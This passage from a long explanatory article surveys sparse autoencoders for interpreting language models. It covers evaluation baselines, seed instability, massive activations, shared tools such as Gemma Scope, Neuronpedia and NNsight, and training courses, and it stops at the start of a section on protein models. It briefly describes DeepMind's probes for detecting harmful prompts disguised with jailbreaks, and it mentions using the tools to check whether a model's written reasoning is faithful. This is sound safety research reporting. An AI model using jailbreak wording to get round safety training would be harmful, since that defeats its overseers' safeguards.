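- JumpReLU learns a threshold θ for each feature. It outputs x if x is above θ and zero otherwise, so with θ = 4.5 the 5.2 passes through unchanged.

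Naming the features is a separate step, and language models now do most of it. One model reads texts that strongly activate a feature and writes a short description. Another model uses the description to predict which new texts will activate the feature. The accuracy of those predictions is the feature's automated interpretability score.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are older than today's language models. According to Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, researchers trained SAEs directly on small images around 2011 and got features that looked like edges, and others were using the TopK rule by 2014. In 2023 Cunningham and colleagues, and separately Anthropic in *Towards Monosemanticity*, applied SAEs to small language models and reported features for Arabic text, DNA sequences and legal terms, among others. In 2024 Anthropic scaled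 the method up to Claude 3 Sonnet in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, where it also found the Golden Gate Bridge feature. The same year, OpenAI scaled SAEs to GPT-4 using TopK in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, and Google DeepMind introduced JumpReLU.

### High scores with random parts

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so researchers judge SAEs by indirect scores. Explained variance, which measures reconstruction, is 1 minus the ratio of the squared error to the total variance of the activations. The automated interpretability score measures how well people, or models standing in for them, can describe a feature. Sparse probing measures how well one or a few features detect a known concept, such as the sentiment of a review. Causal editing measures how well a researcher can change one fact without changing others by adjusting feature strengths, for example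 by making the model place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language Parisians speak.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first tested SAEs on synthetic data built from known directions. They made each activation, a list of 100 numbers, by combining about 20 of 3,200 directions, and they gave each SAE the correct dictionary size and sparsity. When some directions were common and others rare, as in real models, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions and TopK recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered directions were common ones. When every direction was equally common, TopK found 99.9% of them, so the problem was solvable, but BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200.

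They then moved to Gemma 2 2B and built three random baselines for the SAE. A frozen decoder keeps every feature's direction at its random starting value while the encoder trains normally. A frozen encoder fixes at random what each feature responds to, and training sets only its threshold and direction. A soft-frozen decoder lets each direction move, as long as its cosine with the random starting direction stays at 0.8 or more. If the scores really measured what an SAE has learned, these crippled versions should have done much worse. For BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 features, at a middle layer, the averages over three seeds were:

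| Version | Explained variance | Sparse probing, one feature | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen version scored 0.88 on automated interpretability, and the trained SAE scored 0.90. No single baseline matched the trained SAE on every metric. The paper's main claim, that the baselines match trained SAEs, relies on comparing the trained SAE with whichever baseline did best on each metric. Across all the layers and models tested, trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, and did significantly better on probing in 21 and on editing in 20.

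The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. A direction with cosine 0.8 to its starting point can still have a learned component of length 0.6 (because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1), whereas its overlap with any given concept would be only about 0.02 by chance. The encoder also trains freely, and it determines when a feature turns on, which affects the interpretability score. The frozen encoder is a stricter test of interpretability, and only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7. Still, when Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum cosine to 0.95, which limits the learned component to a length of at most 0.31, the probing score fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68.

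Some of the scores do a poor job of separating good SAEs from bad ones. Among tens of thousands of features, a few will match almost any concept by luck, which inflates sparse probing scores. A frozen SAE can also score almost as high as a trained one on causal editing. On Llama 3 8B, Meta's open-weight model, one frozen SAE explained none of the variance and did no better than chance at probing, but it scored 0.485 on editing, against 0.527 for the trained SAE. An editing score near 0.5 is therefore almost no evidence that an SAE is good. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves, which seems right.

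### Different seeds, different features

Many researchers hoped that SAEs would eventually list every feature in a model, so that someone could check the list for dangerous ones. This requires that one correct list exists and that training finds it.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested whether SAEs learn the same features when only the random seed changes. They trained the SAEs on the same activations in the same order. Because the order of features in a dictionary is arbitrary, they matched the features of two SAEs one to one with an algorithm that maximizes the average cosine similarity between partners. They did this separately for encoder and decoder directions, and counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

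By this measure, two SAEs with about 32,000 features each, trained on the small model Pythia 160M, shared 42% of their features. For SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE appeared in no other run.

Some of the unshared features were meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted new examples well (a score of 0.87). The feature matched to it in the other run had a cosine similarity to it of only 0.10 and responded to fragments of longer words. So a single SAE misses features that people would find meaningful, and a concept's absence from its dictionary is poor evidence that the model lacks that concept.

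Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), at the Russian company T-Tech, looked more closely at which features reappear across training runs. For *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, they trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. They defined a feature's reappearance rate as the share of the other 95 runs that contained a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. They called features with a rate of at least 0.95 stable and those at 0.05 or below unstable. About 52% were stable and 10% unstable, and the average rate was about 0.75. This looks much better than 30% or 42%, probably in part because the dictionaries were smaller and the test ignored the encoder.

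Gerasimov and colleagues also found that deleting a random sample of stable features damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions far more than deleting a random sample of unstable ones four times as large. They used the larger sample to compensate for unstable features being active less often. Unstable features more often responded to surface patterns such as capital letters and punctuation, and the word "substring" appeared in 39% of their descriptions, compared with 11% for stable features.

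Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features from one SAE run on GPT-2 covered a subspace (the higher-dimensional version of a plane) that closely approximated the subspace from other runs. This could happen if the model stores several related concepts in one plane. Different pairs of axes can describe the same plane, so one run may learn one pair and the next a rotated pair. No feature would reappear, even though both runs had found the same plane. The researchers reproduced the effect with invented data in which 80 directions were independent and 20 shared a plane. SAEs recovered the 80 independent directions almost every time, but the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The researchers note that this shows the mechanism can cause instability, not that it causes all of it.

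As a further baseline, they trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Those SAEs could still get high interpretability scores, but the share of their features that were stable across seeds fell sharply. Reappearance across seeds may be the best of the checks described here for distinguishing a trained network from an untrained one, though it takes more compute than a single run.

The share of unstable features also depends on the type of SAE. The older ReLU version had almost none (0.3–0.6%) but explained less of the variance (83–86%). When TopK and JumpReLU SAEs both explained 90% of the variance, 12% of TopK features and 4% of JumpReLU features were unstable. Longer training reduces the share, but for TopK SAEs it had levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

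Groups with small budgets face a related problem, because an SAE's reconstruction can look finished long before its features have settled. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. Reconstruction came close to the reference at 25 million tokens. But for one BatchTopK SAE on Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of features strictly matched the reference after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million.

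### When one direction dominates

Explained variance can also hide a large error. In many language models, a few positions in the text, often the first, produce enormous values in a few dimensions of the activation. These values, called massive activations, help direct the model's attention. They also put most of the variance along a single direction, the first principal component (PC1), along which the activations differ most.

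Suppose PC1 holds 99% of the variance. An SAE that reconstructs PC1 perfectly and misses a third of everything else has a total error of 0.33%, so it reports 99.67% of variance explained. In general, if w is PC1's share and the SAE gets PC1 right,

error outside PC1 ≈ reported error / (1 − w).

In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found a more extreme case than this invented one. Their SAEs for Qwen 2.5 7B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the first principal component unexplained.

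The same direction distorts rankings of which features matter most. Researchers often rank features by deleting each one and measuring how much worse the model predicts the next token. Delisle and Tan did this for GPT-2 and found that, on average, 47 of the 50 top-ranked features had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features picked at random. In seven of the ten models they tested, top-ranked features were at least somewhat less likely to have a match than random ones.

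This happens because TopK limits how many features are active but not how strong they are. One feature pointing along PC1 can reconstruct it, and so can several features that point partly along it, if their other components cancel out. Each run finds a different set. Deleting one feature from the set breaks the cancellation and does a lot of damage, so that feature looks important.

This result is compatible with Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that stable features account for most of what a sparse autoencoder does, although the two seem to conflict. The features that rebuild PC1 make up only about 1% of the dictionary, so random samples like those at T-Tech would contain few of them. Delisle and Tan also found that, across whole dictionaries, more important features were slightly more likely to reappear. The exception is at the very top of the importance ranking, where researchers tend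 to look for features to write about.

They offer two remedies. The first is to remove PC1 from the activations before training the SAE and add it back afterwards. In the affected models, this raised the share of top-50 features found in another run from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%, and also improved reconstruction outside PC1. The second, which works on an SAE that has already been trained, is to leave out of the ranking any feature whose squared cosine with PC1 is 0.01 or more. This excluded at most 4% of features and raised that share to 77.5–96%.

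The remedies modestly improved the features' ability to change a model's output. Delisle and Tan tried to flip a model's choice between "is" and "are" by altering five of the 50 top-ranked features. The corrected ranking raised their success rate from zero to 9% on GPT-2, 32% on Pythia 1.4B and 4% on Qwen 2.5 7B.

Some sparse autoencoders (SAEs) don't have the problem. ReLU SAEs with the ordinary penalty avoided it in all eight models compared, and no SAE design showed it in the two Gemma 2 models, where the first principal component (PC1) is weaker. Preprocessing also matters. OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2 rescale every activation first, and on that scale the error outside PC1 is nearly the same as the total error. Neither remedy makes the dictionary as a whole repeatable. Even with PC1 removed, two runs had only 44% to 68% of all features in common.

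### Making the dictionary repeatable

A more ambitious response is to redesign the SAE so that repeated training gives the same result. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) defines an SAE as identifiable if two independent training runs with unlimited data would produce nearly the same dictionary and nearly the same feature strengths for every input, apart from the order and sign of the features.

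Both parts are needed because a dictionary does not always determine a single code for each input. In the worked example above, the dictionary (d₁, d₂, d₃) is fixed, but the activation (3.2, 4.1) has two good codes, one using the first two features and the other using only the third. Two SAEs with identical dictionaries could therefore describe that input in completely different ways. Nelson and colleagues prove that this can happen for some dictionaries however accurate the reconstruction is. They also prove that the ambiguity nearly disappears if the reconstruction error is small, the data are varied enough, and the features used to represent the inputs are close enough to perpendicular.

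In practice they make three changes to a TopK SAE. They allow features to have negative strengths, so that one feature can cover both a direction and its opposite. They add a penalty that pushes features used together towards right angles with each other. And they replace the encoder's single step with five, because one step is often too crude to find the best code.

Nelson and colleagues took the features active in either of two runs and calculated what share was active in both. On synthetic data, the share rose from 11% for ordinary TopK to 99.7% with all three changes. On Pythia 160M, it rose from 40% to 63% with negative strengths alone, fell to 53% when the penalty was added, and ended at 37.5% with the full design, slightly below ordinary TopK. The full design did have the lowest reconstruction error. Results on an image model were similarly mixed. The work helps explain the problem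 but does not yet reliably fix it. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training fails to find the good solutions predicted by the theory.

Pooling several runs may be more practical, though it requires training several SAEs to get one. Gerasimov and colleagues collected features from many SAEs, removed near-duplicates and kept the features that reappeared most often. They then briefly trained new SAEs starting from those features. The new SAEs explained almost as much variance as ordinary ones and had far fewer unstable features.

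### Simple probes did better

SAEs can be useful even if they don't identify the true features, so another way to judge them is by whether they help with a practical task. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test of SAEs on detecting prompts in which a user wants help doing harm.

The researchers expected SAEs to have an advantage on unfamiliar data. An ordinary linear probe uses every number in the activation and may learn accidental patterns in its training examples. They thought a probe that uses only a few SAE features would have to rely on the real concept. They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts, some disguised with jailbreaks (wording meant to get around a model's safety training), and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks the probes hadn't seen.

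The linear probe was almost perfect, with an AUC of 1.0 on the training data and above 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. The best single SAE feature couldn't fit even the training examples well. Probes using around 20 features could, but they did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar prompts, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Retraining the SAEs partly on chat data closed about half the gap. A linear probe trained on the reconstruction ĥ instead of h also did worse on the unfamiliar prompts, by about 0.05, so part of the loss came from the SAE itself. The team cited these results, along with other groups' findings, when it cut back its basic research on SAEs.

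Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in a broader comparison, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, which used 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. They also tried conditions that might favour SAEs, including scarce data, unbalanced classes and wrong labels, and found no overall advantage over good simple methods. In a post about the work, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they describe being repeatedly fooled by promising results that disappeared once they had looked hard for a strong baseline. Wu and colleagues (2025) found similar results for 500 concepts. They also tested steering, and found that asking the model to mention a concept worked better than amplifying the SAE feature for it.

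It is less clear what these failures imply about SAEs. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, commented on the DeepMind post that even a perfect SAE might do worse than a linear probe on this task. "Harmful intent" depends on what the people labelling the data consider harmful, and the model may have no single concept that corresponds to it. In that case, Marks argued, the experiment tests whether classifiers work better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, which isn't really a question about SAEs. A member of the DeepMind team replied that a useful tool should do well on tasks people care about. A small gap would have been fine, they said, but a large one suggests that the SAE missed the right concepts. Smith and colleagues themselves wrote that in hindsight they were much less sure that even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe.

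The objection hardly matters to a group choosing a detector, because the linear probe works better and takes less compute. But if a group is trying to learn how a model represents harm, the result is much weaker evidence against SAEs.

### Discovering concepts instead of detecting them

The DeepMind project had one success with SAEs. Among the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts, the team found one that responded to question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions, so a probe could have done well just by detecting question marks. The team fixed the data before running the comparison, which probably helped the linear probe too.

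Peng and colleagues defend SAEs with cases like this. They argue that in the tasks where SAEs lose, the researcher already knows the concept, such as when detecting basketball players, making the model flatter the user, or removing its knowledge of biological weapons. SAEs do better when the task is to discover the concept, as in finding out what makes people click on a headline, which ideas separate Republican from Democratic speeches in Congress, or what a language model represents while it adds two numbers. A linear probe can't be used for these questions because it needs labelled examples of the concept, and nobody has named the concept yet. They also argue that SAEs should be expected to lose at detection, because a classifier that uses the reconstruction has less information than one that uses the original activation.

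The argument also makes the seed results much less worrying. If an SAE suggests that headlines about protest get more clicks, a researcher can label headlines for protest by hand and check. The result of that check doesn't depend on whether another seed would have produced the same feature. But the argument applies only to positive findings. Someone who searches a dictionary for signs of racial bias and finds none has learned little, because another run might have produced a feature for it.

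Searching a large dictionary also produces false leads. If 16,384 features are unrelated to an outcome, testing each one at the usual 5% level will still flag about 800 of them. Researchers therefore need to confirm any discovery on data they did not use in the search.

Simple methods can compete with SAEs here as well. Kantamneni and colleagues found hidden flaws in datasets by training a linear probe and reading the texts that activated it most strongly. Smith and colleagues think this method might have caught their question marks. Under the DeepMind post, one commenter compared SAEs to clustering, which sorts data into groups that may be useful even if they aren't the true ones. Marks largely agreed and said he had always used SAEs this way.

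Marks also described a kind of task that falls between Peng and colleagues' two categories. For example, a classifier that guesses people's professions from their biographies may rely on gender. The researcher knows about the problem but may have no labelled data that separates gender from profession, and so can't train an ordinary probe to remove it. With an SAE, the researcher can switch off the features that look gendered. Marks considered this use of SAEs more promising than the search for unknown concepts, although he acknowledged that deleting gendered words from the text had since worked well on the same task.

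### What a careful adopter should do and report

The first two steps below require training new SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues trained each of theirs in about 12 hours on one high-end graphics processor, so most university groups can train a few. Someone using a downloaded SAE can do the remaining steps.

1. Train versions with frozen random parts on the same data, and print their scores next to the real ones. Compare them score by score, since an SAE can clearly beat the baselines on one and not on another.
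2. Repeat the training with several seeds, and give the reappearance rate of every feature that the conclusions depend on. If there was only one run, say so and don't treat a missing feature as a finding.
3. Report the reconstruction error outside PC1 as well as the total, and leave features aligned with PC1 out of any ranking by importance.
4. For detection, compare the SAE with a linear probe on the raw activations, using test data from a different source. For steering, compare it with a plain written instruction.
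5. Check any discovered concept on fresh data, and state how many features the search covered.
6. Weight interpretability scores by how often each feature is active. Smith and colleagues point out that otherwise thousands of rare, tidy features can hide a few constantly active ones that nobody can explain.
7. State the type of SAE, its size and sparsity, the layer, and the amount and kind of training text, including its languages.

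## Gemma Scope, Neuronpedia and the shared tools

A university group can usually train a few sparse autoencoders (SAEs), but studying a whole language model takes hundreds of them. In July 2024 Google DeepMind published a set for Gemma 2, its family of open-weight models. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) explained in *Gemma Scope* that the high cost of training a full suite had held back research outside industry. Much of the earlier work on SAEs had used small models, and Anthropic and OpenAI had trained their best-known SAEs on models that outsiders couldn't download.

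### What a full suite costs

A single SAE is fairly small. For Gemma 2 2B, the smallest model in the family, the encoder of an SAE with 16,384 features needs one weight for every pairing of a feature with one of the activation's 2,304 numbers, and so does the decoder:

2 × 2,304 × 16,384 ≈ 75.5 million parameters.

At four bytes each, they take up about 300 megabytes.

But one SAE covers only one place in the model. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers, and Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs at three places in each layer. These were the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. Attention moves information between words, the MLP processes each word separately, and the residual stream is the running total that every layer adds to. Covering all these places with SAEs of 16,384 features each takes 78 SAEs and more than 5 billion parameters, about twice as many as the model has. The team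 also trained wider SAEs, some with about a million features, and covered all 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B and three layers of the 27-billion-parameter model. The main release has more than 400 SAEs, or more than 2,000 counting versions with different sparsity. If each SAE took 12 hours to train, as it did for Korznikov and colleagues, one processor would need 200 days to train 400 SAEs and almost three years to train 2,000.

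Storing the activations also takes a lot of disk space. Each SAE was trained on activations from between 4 and 16 billion tokens. In Gemma 2 2B, the smallest model, one activation takes 9,216 bytes, so 4 billion activations from a single place in the model fill about 37 terabytes. For Gemma 2 9B, 8 billion tokens took about 100 tebibytes per place. The whole project filled about 20 pebibytes of disk and used more than 20% as much computing as OpenAI used to train GPT-3, its large model of 2020.

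The team stored all this because they calculated that keeping activations on disk for 10 to 100 days was typically at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them once. A rough estimate shows why small groups are at a disadvantage. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and running a finished model takes about two. Training the small SAE above therefore takes 0.45 billion operations per token, while running Gemma 2 2B as far as its middle layer takes about 2.5 billion. A group that trains one SAE spends most of its computing on producing activations, whereas a company with enough disk space can run the model once and use the results for hundreds of SAEs.

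### Gemma Scope 2

In December 2025 Google DeepMind released a larger suite for Gemma 3. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, describe SAEs for every layer of five model sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, each in a base version and a chat version. According to a company statement in Open Source For You's *Google DeepMind Open Sources Gemma Scope 2*, the work involved storing about 110 petabytes of data, roughly five times as much as in 2024, and training more than 1 trillion parameters. The licence, CC-BY-4.0, lets anyone use, change and redistribute the SAEs, even commercially, as long as they give credit. (Alibaba has since published a suite of its own, Qwen-Scope.)

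The biggest practical change in Gemma Scope 2 is probably its support for chat models, which safety researchers need because refusals and jailbreaks happen in chat. The 2024 suite covered only one chat model, at three layers, and its makers trained those SAEs on ordinary documents wrapped in chat formatting. For the new suite, the team further trained each base-model SAE on the chat models' own replies to prompts from two public collections of conversations.

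McDougall and colleagues also tried to fix two known flaws. One is feature absorption. Suppose an SAE has a feature for "animal" and another for "dog". On a text about a dog, it can use one fewer feature by activating only "dog" and folding the animal part into that feature's direction. Anyone who uses the "animal" feature to find texts about animals will then miss those about dogs. Matryoshka training, named after the nesting dolls, counters this by requiring the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct the activation by itself, and requiring the same of successively larger parts. General features tend to end up in the first part, which has to reconstruct the activation without the specific features.

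The other flaw was that some features in the 2024 SAEs were active on a very large share of tokens, which makes them hard to interpret. An aggressive extra penalty on frequent features removed every feature active more than 10% of the time. It's less clear that this made the model easier to understand, because the information in those features may have moved into several rarer ones that look easier to interpret individually.

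The suite also includes transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but predict a block's output from its input. They therefore describe a step of the computation, whereas SAEs describe the information present at one point. Researchers can chain transcoder features to trace how a model reached an answer. Versions that span all layers give sparser, more readable traces, but their size grows with the square of the number of layers. Google DeepMind released these versions only for the two smallest models.

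Google DeepMind's team wrote in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that it had "deprioritized fundamental research on tools like SAEs", though it hoped the suite would still be useful to others. It made that decision in the spring, after SAE probes did worse than linear ones in its own tests. In the 2024 Gemma Scope paper's list of open problems, Lieberum and colleagues asked whether SAEs find the "true" concepts in a model. McDougall and colleagues dropped that question from the list in the Gemma Scope 2 paper and asked for practical tasks on which researchers could compare SAEs with simple baselines. This is reasonable for a team that now sees SAEs as one tool among several, but it means that a main supplier of free SAEs has left much of the testing of the method to others.

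### From download to steering

With these tools, a student can study the inside of a model in an afternoon.

1. Load Gemma 2 2B with the transformers package. At two bytes per parameter it takes about 5 gigabytes, so it fits on a gaming graphics card.
2. Load an SAE with SAELens, an open-source library for training and using SAEs. One command does this, given the name of the suite, the layer and the number of features.
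3. Run a sentence through the model, record the activations at the matching layer, and pass them to the SAE. For each token it returns 16,384 feature strengths, nearly all zero. Discard the special marker at the start of the text, because Lieberum and colleagues left it out of the training data.
4. Note the number of a strongly active feature and look it up on the website Neuronpedia. Its page shows the texts that activate the feature most, along with an automatically written label.
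5. Type new sentences into the page to test the label. If it is "dogs", try wolves, hot dogs and a text in another language.
6. Steer the model with the feature, either in code or in the browser.

Mistakes are easiest to miss in step 3. An SAE converts any list of 2,304 numbers into features, even if they are activations from the wrong layer. The SAELens quick-start example uses random numbers as input and runs without an error.

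Neuronpedia lets people explore a model in the browser without writing code. *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025), by Johnny Lin, who runs Neuronpedia, gives an example of steering. Given the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". A trace suggests that it first gets from Dallas to Texas and then looks for a capital. Suppressing a group of features for "capital" changed the answer to "Texas". Suppressing the "Texas" group gave "Albany", the capital of New York, and adding a California feature gave "Sacramento". Lin calls this strong evidence for the hypothesis but not proof. A further test would be to suppress an unrelated group of features of similar size and check that the model still answers "Austin".

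### How Neuronpedia grew

Neuronpedia began in the summer of 2023 as a reference work for the neurons of GPT-2 Small. According to Lin (2025), in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*, it was also a game for a while, with pixel art and leaderboards. Players submitted more than 10,000 explanations of neurons, and half of these scored higher than GPT-4's. In early 2024 the site dropped the game and became a research platform for SAEs, paid for mostly by charitable funds.

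By March 2025, Neuronpedia held more than 60 million features and other learned concepts from 11 models, with more than 50 million explanations. That month Lin released the code and over 4 terabytes of data, so a group can run a private copy for its own model. *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, 2026) announced pages for more than 64 million features from Gemma Scope 2 alone. The site has since added other methods. In November 2026, Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* listed 8.6 million individual neurons from nine models and 1.3 million community explanations.

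These figures measure what is on the site, not how many people use it. Usage figures are much harder to find. Hugging Face, where people download the SAEs, doesn't track downloads for Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* landing page.

### Models too large for one machine

Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's open-weight model with 405 billion parameters, is too large for a gaming graphics card. At two bytes each, the parameters alone take up 810 gigabytes, which requires at least eleven of the 80-gigabyte processors that AI laboratories use.

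In *NNsight and NDIF* (2024), Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues measured how far this kept researchers away from capable models by recording the largest open-weight model in each of 184 interpretability papers. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% used models that score below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gets 25%. Better open models already existed, so the team suspected that hardware and engineering were part of the problem. Small models have improved a lot since then, so a new count would probably look different.

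The NNsight library lets researchers study models on a shared computing service, the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF). A researcher writes ordinary code that reads or changes activations. NNsight records the operations as a graph instead of running them immediately, then sends the graph to NDIF, where a copy of the model is already loaded. The server runs the model, carries out each operation at the right point, and sends back only the values the researcher asked to save. Many people can therefore share one copy of the model, and very little data has to be transferred.

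In one NNsight example, three lines of code set three neurons in layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B to 10, which makes the model reverse the meaning of its answer and produce "lie" instead of "truth". To run the code on NDIF instead of a local machine, the user adds remote=True. A student can therefore debug an experiment on a small model and then repeat it on a huge one. SAELens also works with NNsight, so the same approach can include an SAE if somebody has trained one for that model.

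NDIF runs on a publicly funded supercomputer in Illinois. In *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI*, it reports reaching more than 100 universities and laboratories and more than 1,000 research citations, without defining either count. It also offers Workbench, a web application for people who don't write code. An abstract titled *NDIF* presents the tools to neuroscientists, who can't record or alter a whole brain in fine detail but can do both with an artificial network.

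Access for people outside the United States is less clear. NDIF's *The Fabric* says that anyone in the world can use NNsight on their own hardware, but that the government-funded computers are for users with a US affiliation or collaborator. NDIF's sign-up instructions, however, describe all the hosted models as open for public use. The US National Science Foundation, which funds the project, describes it in *NAIRR at 2 years* as a service for US researchers. If the narrower rule applies, a researcher in Dhaka or Nairobi without a large computer needs an American partner.

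### Learning the tools

Many newcomers learn these methods through ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, a course of up to five weeks in London that trains people for technical work on AI safety. Its week on interpretability includes superposition, linear probes and SAEs. ARENA received 571 applications for its May and June 2026 course, up from about 370 for the previous one, and 26 people finished. Twelve of the 26 had or were working towards a doctorate, in fields that included epidemiology and particle physics. The group came from the UK, the EU, the United States, Canada, India and Argentina. On average, participants rated their skill in interpretability at 3.7 out of 10 beforehand and a little over 6 afterwards, though several reported getting through only about half of the interpretability material.

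More people use the course materials than take the course. *Widening AI Safety's talent pipeline* describes a part-time version held in Sydney and Melbourne in 2025, with 14 full-day Saturday sessions. Nineteen of the 21 participants completed it.

The people behind these tools overlap heavily. Callum McDougall founded ARENA and led the writing of the Gemma Scope 2 paper. He also wrote software that reproduces an earlier design by Anthropic, which Neuronpedia adapted for its feature pages. ARENA planned to switch its exercises to Gemma Scope 2. SAELens and Neuronpedia belong to the same organisation, and Neuronpedia runs several of its models through NNsight. This overlap makes the tools fit together unusually well, but it also means that a few people's choices, such as which layer to use in an example or which warning to leave out, can end up in the work of students they never meet.

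### Which warnings reach the user

Lieberum and colleagues, and later McDougall and colleagues, wrote that researchers hadn't agreed on a reliable way to measure an SAE's quality. They also asked how well claims about the meaning of features hold up. In 2024 Lieberum and colleagues tested the SAEs on different kinds of text and found that they did worst on Europarl, a multilingual collection of European Parliament proceedings, probably because the training text was mostly English. The Gemma Scope 2 paper doesn't compare results across kinds of text.

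Few of these warnings appear where people download the tools. The card in Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* repository for the 4-billion-parameter chat model includes sensible advice on how many features to choose and how sparse they should be, but nothing on seeds, baselines or the reliability of labels. In its *Gemma Scope* documentation, Google suggests using the suite to study refusals and to check whether a model's written reasoning is faithful, also without a caveat. Readers can still find the warnings in the linked papers.

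| Where a user might look | Seeds | Baselines | Reliability of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lieberum and colleagues, paper | No repeats listed | Asks for fair comparisons | Open question |
| McDougall and colleagues, paper | Repeats for some SAEs | Asks for simple baselines | Open question |
| Google DeepMind, card for the 4B chat model | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Google, documentation | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
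| SAELens, front page | Nothing | Tutorials with synthetic data | Nothing |
| Neuronpedia, 2024 launch post | Nothing | Plans for benchmarks | Warns that labels are imperfect |

The card and the documentation both compare SAEs to a microscope, which could mislead a beginner, because two good microscopes show the same cell, while the SAEs that Paulo and Belrose trained with different seeds shared fewer than half their features. The claims are also stronger in material for the public. The team wrote in the announcement that Matryoshka training had helped to reduce feature absorption, but Google DeepMind wrote on its product page, *Gemma Scope*, that the training helps SAEs "resolve flaws".

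Neuronpedia does better, partly because it gives users a way to act on its warning. Its launch post cautioned that the texts that activate a feature most strongly can mislead, and gave this as the reason for letting users test features on their own sentences. The post also admitted that the automatic explanations were "not currently amazing". The models that write them have improved enormously since then, but the site has too many explanations for people to check them all. Reading 50 million at one minute each would take one person 95 years without stopping.

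The software's defaults also matter. The sample code in SAELens' *Training SAEs* sets the seed to 42 and trains one SAE, so a student who copies it gets a single run. A second run needs only a different seed and more computing time.

Users of Gemma Scope 2 can check whether a feature reappears under a different random seed without training anything themselves. McDougall and colleagues released dictionaries trained with different seeds at four layers of each model, for one combination of dictionary size and sparsity. The technical paper mentions these repeats in a note under a table, but the model card for the 4-billion-parameter chat model doesn't mention them. The card's sample code also requests layer 12, which is one of the four layers the paper lists for the 270-million-parameter model but not for this one. The card names the smaller model by mistake elsewhere, so somebody probably copied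 the text from that model's card.

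## Sparse autoencoders in biology and hospital records

Gemma Scope and Neuronpedia cover models of ordinary text, so researchers who work with proteins, cells or patient records have had to train their own sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They spend much less on this than Google DeepMind did, because many of their models are small. In the smallest of the ESM-2 protein models, which Meta released in 2022, an activation has 320 numbers. An SAE with 10,240 features for that model has about 6.6 million parameters, less than a tenth as many as the small Gemma SAE described above.

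Unlike people who study chatbots, biologists also have databases in which experts have labelled the parts of hundreds of thousands of proteins. A researcher can score an SAE by counting how many of its features match these labels. The early studies relied heavily on such matches. Two studies from 2026 used harder tests and got much less favourable results.

### What a protein language model learns

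A protein is a chain of amino acids. Biologists write each of the 20 standard kinds of amino acid as a letter, so a protein becomes a string such as MGPPGPP. A protein language model trains on millions of these unlabeled strings, usually by predicting hidden letters. To predict them well, the model must use regularities in the strings, many of which have biological causes. For example, two positions that touch in the folded protein tend to change together over evolution. Researchers use the trained model's activations to predict a protein's structure, its function or the effect of a mutation.

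Biologists want to look inside protein models partly to check what the models have learned. Earlier work suggested that they mostly store patterns of which positions in a protein evolve together and learn little of the physics of folding. A drug designer would want to know this before trusting a prediction about a protein unlike any in the training data.

Researchers train sparse autoencoders on protein models partly to learn about biology. *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology* (Adams, Bai and colleagues, 2025) calls this "studying the model to study the biology". A feature in a chatbot seldom teaches anyone something new about English, but nobody reads protein sequences fluently, so a feature that no biologist recognises might represent a real pattern that people have missed.

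### How InterPLM matched features to labels

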